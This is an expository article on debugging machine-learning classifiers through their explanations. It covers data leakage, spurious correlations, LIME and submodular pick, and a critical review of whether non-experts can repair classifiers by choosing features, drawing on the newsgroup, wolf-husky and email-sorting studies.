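# Debugging machine-learning models with explanations, and whether non-experts can choose features from them

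## How reading a model's explanations becomes a way to debug it

In explanation-based debugging, people read explanations of a machine-learning model and point out what looks wrong, and a developer changes the model to fix it. An explanation here is any information about why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as emails or medical images into classes. Researchers disagree about how well the method works. They disagree most about whether people with no machine-learning training can improve a model by reading its explanations and choosing which features it may use.

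A feature is one input variable that a model uses, such as a patient's age or the presence of a word in an email. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, from which it learns patterns that link the features to the labels. They keep other labelled examples out of training, using some (the development set) to guide their choices as they build the model and others (the test set) to measure the final result. A good test score is a reason to expect good results on new data of the same kind, but a much weaker one when the whole collection shares a defect, because the test set then has the defect too.

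### Accurate for a bad reason

Entrants to the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, had to detect breast cancer from images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer, and described each suspicious spot in an image with 117 numerical features. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that they won partly by noticing that a patient's ID number predicted cancer. Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% of the 414 with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000. The other 1,044 had IDs above 4,000,000, and the 18 with cancer were all at the bottom of that range, alongside only 3 healthy patients. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more positive cases. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, use the term leakage for this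 kind of defect, in which the data contain information about the answer that the model should not legitimately have.

Held-out accuracy could not expose the problem because the pattern also held in the competition's test data. On the half of the training data that the IBM team set aside for its own tests, giving a linear model each patient's ID range raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, on a measure that rewards finding sick patients at a low rate of false alarms. A developer who went by the score would keep the ID. At a hospital with its own numbering system, the model would then perform worse than it did in testing, and possibly worse than a model trained without IDs. Such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

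The same defect still turns up. In *Label leakage through file headers*, a company preprint, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) ran simple checks on six public mammography datasets. In one part of a Chinese dataset, the serial number in the patient ID predicted malignancy on test data with an AUC of 0.9926. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random sick case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They added this check only after the data had passed the checks they had planned. A model given only pixels has no access to the serial number, and they did not test whether anything in the images varies with it. Their wider point doesn't depend on whether it does. When the label can be recovered from something non-diagnostic, other teams can train on the same data and get the same high score, so the agreement is no evidence about disease.

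In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a trade-off which implies that relying on such a link can improve performance on data like the training data, so the score may be high partly because of the fault.

### Spurious correlations and bugs

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in this sense, yet it is stable and could help with prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed the research literature and found very few papers using a causal definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm.

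From here on, a spurious correlation means a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. A person reading an explanation, however, mostly judges whether a feature is relevant, meaning whether a human would go by it. The two judgements agree for a patient ID, but they can differ when a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations created by how the data was sampled, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from correlations that exist in the world, such as the water behind most waterbirds. Someone who removes the water as a feature is right that it doesn't make a bird a waterbird, but may still make the model less accurate on ordinary photographs.

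*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model produce wrong predictions or learn associations that cause errors. It sorts bugs by where they occur. Data contamination covers spurious signals and wrong labels in the training set. Model contamination is damage to the model's parameters, for instance when faulty code resets some of them. Test-time contamination covers inputs unlike those the model trained on.

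This differs from a bug in ordinary software, where, according to *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), developers encode the logic directly. A programmer can look for the line that does the wrong thing. A trained classifier has no line of code about patient IDs, only numbers that an algorithm fitted to data. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) notes that the defect may lie in the data, the learning program or the framework underneath. A wrong classification also need not indicate a bug, because no statistical model is right every time, as *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out. A bug can even make a model right more often, as it did in the KDD Cup case.

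### A classifier as a sum of word weights

The easiest classifier to explain is a linear one. For text, let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the words in the vocabulary, with xⱼ = 1 if word j occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Training gives each word a weight wⱼ and sets a constant b. The model then computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and picks one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below.

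Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages in a Christian one. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data while relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Their classifier was more complicated than a weighted sum, but a linear one can go wrong in the same way. As an invented example, suppose b is 0, positive weights count towards atheism, and the weights are +2 for "Posting", +1 for "Host", −1.5 for "church" and −0.5 for "God". A message from the Christian newsgroup with all four words scores +1, so the model classifies it as atheism. Without "Posting" and "Host", it scores −2 and the model classifies it correctly.

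Feature selection means choosing which features a model may use. Algorithms commonly choose features by how well they predict the label in the available data, and by that standard "Posting" is an excellent feature. A person who removes it is using knowledge about religion and email that the data do not contain. Such knowledge is the reason to hope that people can help select features.

A feature attribution explains one output by giving each input feature a score for its contribution. In the linear classifier, the score of word j is wⱼxⱼ, so the misfiled message gets +2 for "Posting", +1 for "Host", −1.5 for "church" and −0.5 for "God". Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" count for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows. These explanations are local because they cover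 one prediction, while a global explanation describes the whole model, as the full table of weights does for the linear classifier. More complex models have no such table, but some methods can estimate local scores without looking inside the model. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model around one prediction.

A local explanation covers only the features of one input, so a reader finds a rare faulty word only by opening a message that contains it. A global explanation of a complex model may be too coarse to show small faults.

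Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a patient-ID leak like the one in the cancer data and argue that an attribution would expose it, because the ID would appear in the list of reasons and anyone can see that it is not a symptom. This argument is convincing for the ID but less so for the other features, which Perlich and colleagues suspected also revealed where a patient's data came from. Testing this on non-cancerous spots alone, they found that a simple model could use the 117 features to recognise patients with IDs below 20,000 with an AUC of 0.865, and those with IDs above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. The organisers had not described any of these features, so a reader could not have made sense of a list of the most influential ones.

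The method can work well when the feature is something a person can recognise. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training recordings of a model that classifies emotions in speech. In its example, the explanation marked the cough as the most important part of the recording, and over the whole test the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. The experimenters already knew the coughs were there, however. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detection in general remains a significant challenge for current methods.

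### The three-step loop

Seeing the fault is only part of the job. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language-processing models, note that some researchers use "debugging" for finding the causes of errors and others insist that it include the repair. They take the stricter view, and describe a loop of three steps:

1. Explain: people receive explanations of the model, which may reveal bugs.
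2. Collect feedback: they respond, for instance by marking the words that should not matter.
3. Update: the developer uses the feedback to change the model, by adjusting its parameters, its training data or its training process.

For the newsgroup classifier, a person would see "Posting" at the top of the list and mark it as irrelevant. The developer would then delete the word from the training messages and retrain the classifier. This process can run once or many times, with new explanations after each update.

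The survey distinguishes two roles. The feedback provider reads the explanations and responds to them, while the developer trains the model and organises the debugging process. One person may do both, but developers of a model that sorts medical records will rarely know enough to judge its explanations, so they may ask doctors. After release, users of an email program can give feedback on the folders it suggests, and a routine the developers wrote in advance can update the model without them.

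Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found 15 studies that ran the loop on language tasks. The counts below come from their overview of those studies.

| | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Task | text classification 13 (one also tested questions about images); questions about tables 1; judging whether one sentence follows from another 1 |
| Explanations | local only 10; global only 2; both 3 |
| Source of feedback | selected participants 7; crowd workers 3; simulation 4; not reported 1 |

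All 15 studies used English data, and 5 used the same newsgroup collection that contains the "Posting" problem, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. Text classification is popular partly because untrained people can read a list of words and say which should be removed. The survey repeats a criticism that the bugs in such experiments are often artifacts that simple text cleaning, such as deleting punctuation, would remove, so success on them is weak evidence about harder faults. Four of the studies had no human feedback. The survey also left out work that revealed bugs without fixing them, so it is a poor guide to how often people notice faults.

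### Four tasks and three groups of people

Claims that explanations "help people debug" conflate at least four tasks: noticing that a model is faulty, naming the cause, choosing which features to change, and improving the model. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The KDD Cup team noticed the leak and was roughly right about its cause, guessing different medical institutions when the organisers said it was different time periods. But the team kept the ID because the competition rewarded it. Dropping the ID would have lowered the team's measured score, and the remaining features would still have leaked the source. Any repair of this sort will look harmful on a test set that shares the fault, so improvement has to be measured on data where the spurious link is absent.

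In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people noticed that a model was faulty without learning the cause from its explanations. The experiment asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. When a model relied on the background of the pictures, most participants said that the attributions did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three attribution methods tested, against 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because they could see its wrong predictions.

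Who judges an explanation matters as much as the task. Crowd workers, hired through online platforms, have everyday knowledge and vary in how careful they are. Subject experts, such as doctors, know the field the model works in. Practitioners build or maintain models, or have the training to. "Non-expert" here means anyone without machine-learning training, which includes crowd workers and most doctors, though the two groups may see very different things in the same explanation. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field when they take a chest X-ray. A crowd worker might notice a bright patch outside the lungs and wonder what it was. A radiology technician would recognize the token, and a practitioner would probably think to check whether its position differs between hospitals.

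Results from one group of users therefore may not hold for another. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), a recent version of the loop for image classifiers, computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in six sessions. Their results are weak evidence of what a crowd worker or a doctor could do with the same interface.

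## The case that non-experts can repair a classifier by deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to repair their newsgroup classifier, which relied on the words "Posting" and "Host". The workers saw explanations of the classifier and chose which words it should stop using. The researchers report that after three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the resulting classifiers did much better on text from outside the newsgroups. They conclude that explanations made the repair "easy enough that machine learning knowledge is not required".

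In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language introduction published by O'Reilly, Ribeiro and colleagues write that people often have good intuition that is hard to capture in evaluation metrics. They argue that people can apply this knowledge to a model only if they can see what the model based its predictions on. For example, the developer of an article recommender may prefer a model with a lower test score because the higher-scoring one favours clickbait, which the developer expects to drive readers away. Little of this knowledge is about machine learning, so non-experts may have it too, and can use it if they can read the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest presenting the explanation as a short list of weighted words.

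A list of the words behind a prediction is useful for repair only if the classifier really used those words. The reader also has to see lists for enough different messages to cover most of the words the classifier relies on. "Why Should I Trust You?" introduces LIME to produce the lists and submodular pick to choose the messages.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME needs only the probabilities that the classifier gives for different inputs. It first describes the text or image in terms a person can understand, whatever features the classifier uses internally. For text, the description is a row of ones and zeros recording which words are present. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and records which are visible and which are greyed out.

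LIME then makes altered copies of the message by deleting words at random. It draws how many words to keep and then which ones, so some copies are nearly complete and others have only a word or two left. The classifier gives a probability for each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the next step, with a weight of

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original, z is the copy, D is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, D is the cosine distance. If each word counts once, a copy that keeps m of the message's n words is at a distance of 1 − √(m/n).

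As an invented example, suppose a message consists of the words "Posting", "Host", "church" and "God", and σ is 0.25. The original and four copies might come out like this:

| Words kept | Classifier's probability of atheism | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posting, Host, church, God | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Host, church, God | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Posting, Host, God | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| church, God | 0.15 | 0.25 |
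| church | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Finally, LIME looks for a linear formula that matches these probabilities. Here one fits perfectly: start from 0.40, add 0.30 for "Posting" and 0.15 for "Host", and subtract 0.20 for "church" and 0.05 for "God". Those four word weights are the explanation. Real classifiers rarely follow a straight line so neatly, so LIME takes the formula g with the smallest weighted error over all the copies:

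L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy and z′ is that copy's row of ones and zeros. The full objective is to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) over g, where Ω(g) penalises complexity. For text, the penalty is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K words exactly is too hard, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen words.

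*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) uses an example to show how to read a LIME score. A classifier built from 500 decision trees gave one newsgroup message a 0.58 probability of being about atheism. LIME gave the word "Posting" a score of 0.15, so deleting that word should lower the probability to about 0.43.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they already knew. They trained simple models on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than 10 words, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. They acknowledge that LIME's linear formula may fail if the classifier is highly non-linear even for texts very close to the original. The choice of patches or words also limits what an explanation can express, so a list of patches can't explain why a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

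The random deletions can also make the classifier less accurate, because LIME's copies lose about half their words. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that on a dataset of sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell by 16.38 points on LIME's copies, compared with 3.52 points when only one word was missing. LIME's explanations are therefore based partly on how the classifier handles mangled text that would never occur in use.

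People can also misread an accurate list of words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separates messages about electronics from messages about cryptography. For one message, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every trial, and the paper describes these words as relevant and as making the model seem very credible. But Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words may well indicate who wrote the message rather than its topic. If researchers can miss this problem, crowd workers presumably can too.

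### Choosing which explanations to show

Nobody will read an explanation for every message in a large collection. Submodular pick takes the number of explanations a person is willing to read, B, and looks for the B messages whose explanations together cover the most important words.

It first builds a table W with a row for each message and a column for each word, in which each entry is the size of that word's weight in that message's explanation. The importance of a word is the square root of its column total, so a word that helps to explain many messages is more important than one that helps to explain few. The coverage of a set of messages is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Here is an invented table in which every weight is 1 or 0:

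| | Posting | Host | God | church | Bible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Message C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Message D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the person will read two explanations. The method picks message B first because it covers 1.73 + 1.41 + 1.41 = 4.56, more than any other message. A and C would then add nothing, because B already covers their words. D adds 2, so the method picks it second. Of the six possible pairs, only B and D show all five words, so a random choice would succeed one time in six.

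Adding the message that increases coverage most at each step guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This may not find the best set, but finding it exactly is too slow for large collections. The guarantee follows from submodularity, which gives the method its name. Submodularity means that a message never adds more coverage after others have joined the set than it would have before.

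The measure ranks words higher when they matter in many messages. A faulty word that affects only a few predictions therefore has low importance, and the reader may never see it.

### Telling a bad classifier from a better one

Before asking anyone to repair the newsgroup classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could distinguish it from a better one. They made the better one by removing many of the features that would not generalise and training the same kind of classifier on the rest. They collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to measure both classifiers on text without newsgroup headers or the names of frequent posters.

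| | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on religion web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Hand-cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the newsgroup score would choose the wrong classifier. Neither classifier does well on the web pages, where guessing would be right half the time. Even the cleaned classifier scores 19.6 points lower there than on the newsgroup messages. Some of that drop may come from faulty words the researchers missed. Some may come from web pages being written differently from newsgroup messages, which deleting words might not fix.

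The crowd workers had basic knowledge of religion. For each of 6 messages, they saw the text and the two classifiers' explanations side by side, with up to 6 words per explanation. They chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four settings, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The messages were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four settings, and did best with LIME and submodular pick together.

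However, everyone in the study saw explanations, so the results show which explanations work better but not how much they help compared with seeing only the messages and predictions. Comparing two lists is also easier than judging one. Someone who sees "Posting" in one list and "God" in the other only has to prefer the second, but a developer with a single classifier has no second list.

In an earlier simulation, the same researchers tested how well an ideal user could choose between two classifiers. They added 10 artificial features to the product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user, programmed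 to distrust every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with the greedy method. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulation assumes that the user can recognise a bad feature on sight, so it does not show whether non-experts can.

### Deleting words in three rounds

The repair experiment started from the worse classifier. In each round, a crowd worker saw 10-word explanations for 10 messages and marked the words that the classifier should no longer use. The workers were unfamiliar with feature selection and judged the words by their meaning. They had no access to the religion web pages and did not know they existed.

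In the first round, 10 people deleted words, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately with each person's deletions. In the second round, five people worked on each of those 10 classifiers, producing 50. In the third, five people worked on each of the 50, producing 250. Each final classifier therefore reflects three successive sessions, starting with the choices of one of the first 10 people.

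Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the model generalised better after every round. The original paper plots accuracy on the religion pages for each round but does not give the values. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the final classifiers generalised "much better" than the original, and that submodular pick beat random selection. A session took 3.6 minutes on average, so one path of three sessions took just under 11 minutes. The full tree of 310 sessions would have taken more than 18 hours, but a developer needs only one path. The paths' accuracies also became more similar with each round.

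The average path removed 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, a small part of the vocabulary. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019), which rebuilt the Christianity and atheism classifier for other purposes, counted 19,666 distinct words in the messages. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues see this agreement, along with the narrowing spread in accuracy, as evidence that the workers were converging on "similar correct models".

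The experiment measured success on pages that did not share the newsgroup faults, and the workers could not tune their choices to those pages. An improvement there is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test data.

The cause of the rise is less clear. Three rounds of 10 explanations with 10 words each can show at most 300 different words. If an average path removed 200, the workers deleted at least two-thirds of the different words they saw, and more if words recurred. That looks more like a simple rule of keeping the obviously religious words than careful selection. The rule works well on this classifier because so many of its most influential words were junk. For the same reason, deleting a random two-thirds of the influential words might also have helped, but nobody tested that. The number of deletions also complicates the comparison between submodular pick and random selection,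 since workers who saw messages chosen by submodular pick removed 43 more words. Their classifiers may have improved because they saw worse words or because they deleted more of them.

The experiment also had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations. Such a group could have worked from a plain list of the most common words in the training messages, which would also have included "Posting". If they had done as well as the workers who saw explanations, the improvement would be due mostly to the workers' knowledge of religion and email, and little of it to LIME. Non-experts would still be able to repair the classifier, but there would be much less reason to show them explanations.

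The workers also didn't have to discover that anything was wrong, because the researchers chose data they knew to be flawed and the task implied that some words should be deleted. We don't know what the workers would have done with a sound classifier, and this matters because someone who deletes two-thirds of the words on the screen could easily make a good model worse. The researchers could have tested this with the hand-cleaned classifier. Much also depends on what the workers thought they were doing. Deleting words that have nothing to do with religion is a different task from deleting words that will not help classify other data, and the paper describes the task without reproducing the instructions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends that studies of explanations report their instructions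 and control conditions as experimental psychologists do.

### What people notice without explanations

Only one of the three human studies recorded what people thought before they saw any explanations. Its subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, rather than non-experts, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people already somewhat familiar with spurious correlations.

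The researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The students first saw 10 of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two were a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

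| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations are by far the most likely cause of the large rise from 12 to 25, since they pointed directly to the snow. The students were also far more certain of the answer afterwards, whereas before they had all speculated about other patterns too. But some of the change may come from seeing the pictures and answering the questions a second time, since no comparison group did this without explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier from its predictions alone, and because they didn't also judge a sound classifier, we can't tell whether explanations made them more discerning or just more suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues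 did include a sound model in their later study of animal classifiers, and their participants rejected the model that relied on backgrounds much less clearly.

The wolf study also stops at diagnosis, as nobody tried to repair the classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence of what non-experts miss without explanations. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) had 48 people, none of them computer science majors, look for mistakes made by a newsgroup classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that these people looked at many mistakes but did not notice the serious problems in the data, which suggests that looking at raw data is not enough. They add that many researchers had missed the same problems and unwittingly published classifiers that would not generalise.

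If trained researchers can work with a dataset for years without seeing its faults, a tool that puts "Posting" at the top of a list is clearly useful. The 48 participants are weaker support, because they had a different task. Groce and colleagues were studying how to help people find wrong labels quickly. Their participants checked whether a classifier had filed messages under the right topic, with 10 minutes for each set of 200 messages, which contained about 30 errors. They found 6.5 errors on average without help, and 12.2 when the interface pointed them to the classifier's least confident predictions. They were not asked to judge the classifier's reasons or the quality of the data. The topics were cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. The religious messages came from a Christian newsgroup, and none came from the atheism newsgroup, where "Posting" had been such a strong clue.

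One message in that study shows how different the two jobs are. Its sender asked whether anyone knew anything about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the classifier classified it with high confidence as being about computers. When the interface highlighted messages that lacked the most informative words, 19 of 23 participants caught the error. When it highlighted low-confidence predictions, 9 of 24 did. These participants could mark the label as wrong just by knowing that a mission is a religious undertaking, without any idea of what had misled the classifier.

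Groce and colleagues also mention a result that bears on the missing comparison group. Their own participants labelled an average of 55 messages in 10 minutes, which raised accuracy by 3%. In another study on newsgroup messages, people spent 10 minutes entering words and phrases they associated with each topic. They entered only about 32, and accuracy rose by 5%. They supplied the words themselves instead of picking them from LIME's list. The two studies differed in other ways, and a gain on newsgroup messages doesn't show whether a classifier has stopped relying on headers. But the result suggests that ordinary people's knowledge of words can help improve a classifier without LIME, which makes it harder to assume that LIME was essential to the repair.

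### The lack of a replication

As of 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the word-deletion experiment with non-experts, although one may have gone unnoticed. None of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey repeats it, and only two besides the original used crowd workers. Part of the work would be easy to redo, because the code repository *lime experiments*, under the username marcotcr, includes the religion web pages and the simulation scripts. Its file list has nothing labelled as the crowd workers' deletions, so anyone comparing them with random deletions would probably have to recruit new people.

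Two other studies tested related claims. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) also corrected LIME's explanations on newsgroup messages, and the corrected model gave better explanations than one without corrections. But the user was simulated. An algorithm had marked about a fifth of the words as relevant in advance, and the simulated user rejected the rest, so the study did not test whether people know which words to reject. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) did use people. Its 367 participants judged explanations of classifiers for Amazon reviews, with three workers answering each question. The study compared nine explanation methods, including LIME, but it used the answers only to evaluate the explanations and did not feed them back into the classifiers.

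*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) is the most direct challenge. It found that interactive feature selection did not improve a sentiment classifier on average, though its task differed from the newsgroup repair.

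## The case for letting users explain their corrections back to the system

The crowd workers who deleted words from the newsgroup classifier would never have to use it. Simone Stumpf, Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues, a group centred on Oregon State University, have studied people who use a classifier themselves, such as someone whose email program sorts new mail into folders. The program keeps learning from the user's mail after the developers have finished with it, and only the user knows what each folder is for. The group therefore argues that the user should be able to ask why a message was put in a particular folder, and to correct the program's reasons as well as its labels.

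In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) give the example of an engineer called Alice. Her colleague Bob emails her about hockey, work and other things, and she wants to sort these messages into a sports folder, a project folder and a folder named after him. If she moves a hockey message from Bob into the sports folder, the program can't determine whether the reason was hockey or Bob, and it may start filing all his mail under sports. More examples would resolve this, but the hockey season may be over before Bob has sent enough of them. If Alice could tell the program that "hockey" was the reason, one correction might be enough.

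Alice's program goes wrong for a different reason from the newsgroup classifier: it has seen too few messages. Labelling more of them would fix the problem, though more slowly than explaining corrections. More newsgroup messages would not have stopped that classifier from relying on "Posting", because they would have contained the word too. The case for having Alice explain her corrections therefore depends on whether doing so improves her program more than spending the same effort on labels.

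### What people offer when nothing restricts them

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, began with a study on paper. They took 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders, had learning algorithms sort them again, and printed the results with explanations. Each explanation was a rule, a set of keywords or a comparison with similar messages. Thirteen students with no computer science background spent 15 minutes on each kind of explanation and could suggest improvements in any form they liked. The researchers used pens and printouts partly because people criticise something more freely when it looks unfinished.

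Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues recall in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* that the students willingly gave "a generous amount of rich feedback". According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the most prominent suggestions were to add or remove words, to change how much a word counts, and to use combinations of words. The students found rules and keywords easier to follow than similar messages, and some could not see how the absence of a word could make the program more certain. Their suggestions drew mainly on common sense and a knowledge of English, which most non-experts have. They had little else to go on because they were sorting a stranger's mail, whereas Alice would also know who Bob is.

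*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) examined a harder task, coding, in which social scientists label each segment of a transcript with a category such as "Seeking Information". Nine psychology and human–computer interaction students corrected transcripts that they were told a computer had coded. In fact, a researcher had coded them by hand, and the experimenters had then changed 30% of the codes at random. The students often pointed to whole segments, or to phrases such as "Why does", as a sign that the speaker wanted information. They mentioned relationships between words or segments 44 times, and 34 times they chose a code by ruling out the others. A classifier that counts single words can't use most of this reasoning, and an interface that only lets people cross words off a list would not have revealed it.

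### Asking an email program "why"

Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, built an email sorter that could answer nine questions, such as why a message would go to the Personal folder, why it wouldn't go to Bankruptcy, or why a particular word mattered to a folder. For three of the questions, the answer included a chart with a bar for every word. Each bar's position showed the probability that a message in a given folder contained the word, on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Required". Users could drag any bar up or down, and the program immediately recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox.

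Twenty-two students without computer science backgrounds worked in pairs to sort 50 Enron messages into five folders. The researchers recorded their conversations and counted the obstacles they met. Pairs met an average of 29 obstacles in 40 minutes, and one pair met 66. In 41% of these cases, the students did not know which word or message to change. In another 29%, they did not understand how a change affected the rest of the program. For example, one pair raised the word "resume" to "required" and could not see why nothing happened.

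The chart had about 16,000 words, and changing many of them made little or no difference to where a message went. Even a complete explanation is not much help if users can't find the words that matter. Some people also worked on one folder at a time and gave it many more examples than the other folders, and the classifier then sent much of the remaining inbox there. The study was designed to find such difficulties rather than to show that the classifier improved, so we can't judge from it whether the students' corrections were any good.

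Kulesza and colleagues did test this in their 2010 study, in which 74 people with no machine-learning experience used AutoCoder, a program that learned to code transcripts from their examples. Everyone could see the words behind each prediction and suggest others. One version of AutoCoder offered only these features. A second gave extra detail about the classifier's reasons, such as which missing words had mattered. A third gave extra detail about its output, with pie charts of its confidence and a bar showing how often it chose each code. A fourth gave both kinds of extra detail.

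The researchers compared a classifier that learned only from people's codes with one that also used their suggested words. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the classifier's predictions for a category are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds). The suggestions helped only in the version with extra output information alone, where F1 rose by 18% on average, with individual results ranging from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. In the other three versions, including the one with both kinds of extra information, F1 did not change significantly and many of the suggestions did more harm than good. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that so many displays confused people. That is possible, but because the extra output information helped only when it was shown alone, it needs a second experiment before anyone relies on it.

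The displays also influenced what people told the program. One participant relied on the pie chart when unsure of a code. Another favoured one code over another to "teach the computer to be equal". Corrections like these don't give the program any of the person's knowledge about the transcript.

### How EluciDebug turns a correction into a new prediction

By 2015 the group had used its experience to develop seven principles and build a new prototype, EluciDebug, which looks like an email program with two folders.

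| Principle | What it asks for | What EluciDebug does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be sound | Do not describe the model as simpler than it is | Takes the size of each word on screen from the model's own probabilities |
| Be complete | Leave out nothing the model uses | Shows every feature, and the effect of folder size |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation readable | Starts with only 10 words |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | Lets users add, remove and reweight words in the chart |
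| Be reversible | Let people take back a harmful change | Has an undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | Do not appear to ignore the user | Keeps a reweighted word's relative strength as new labels arrive |
| Show incremental changes | Make the effect of each action visible | Marks changed predictions and confidence levels |

LIME's explanations would fail on soundness because LIME replaces the classifier with a simpler formula, and on completeness because it lists only a few words. EluciDebug satisfies both by using a classifier small enough to show in full. It picks its 10 starting words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present helps predict the folder. In the researchers' offline tests, increasing the number of words from 10 to 50 did not improve F1.

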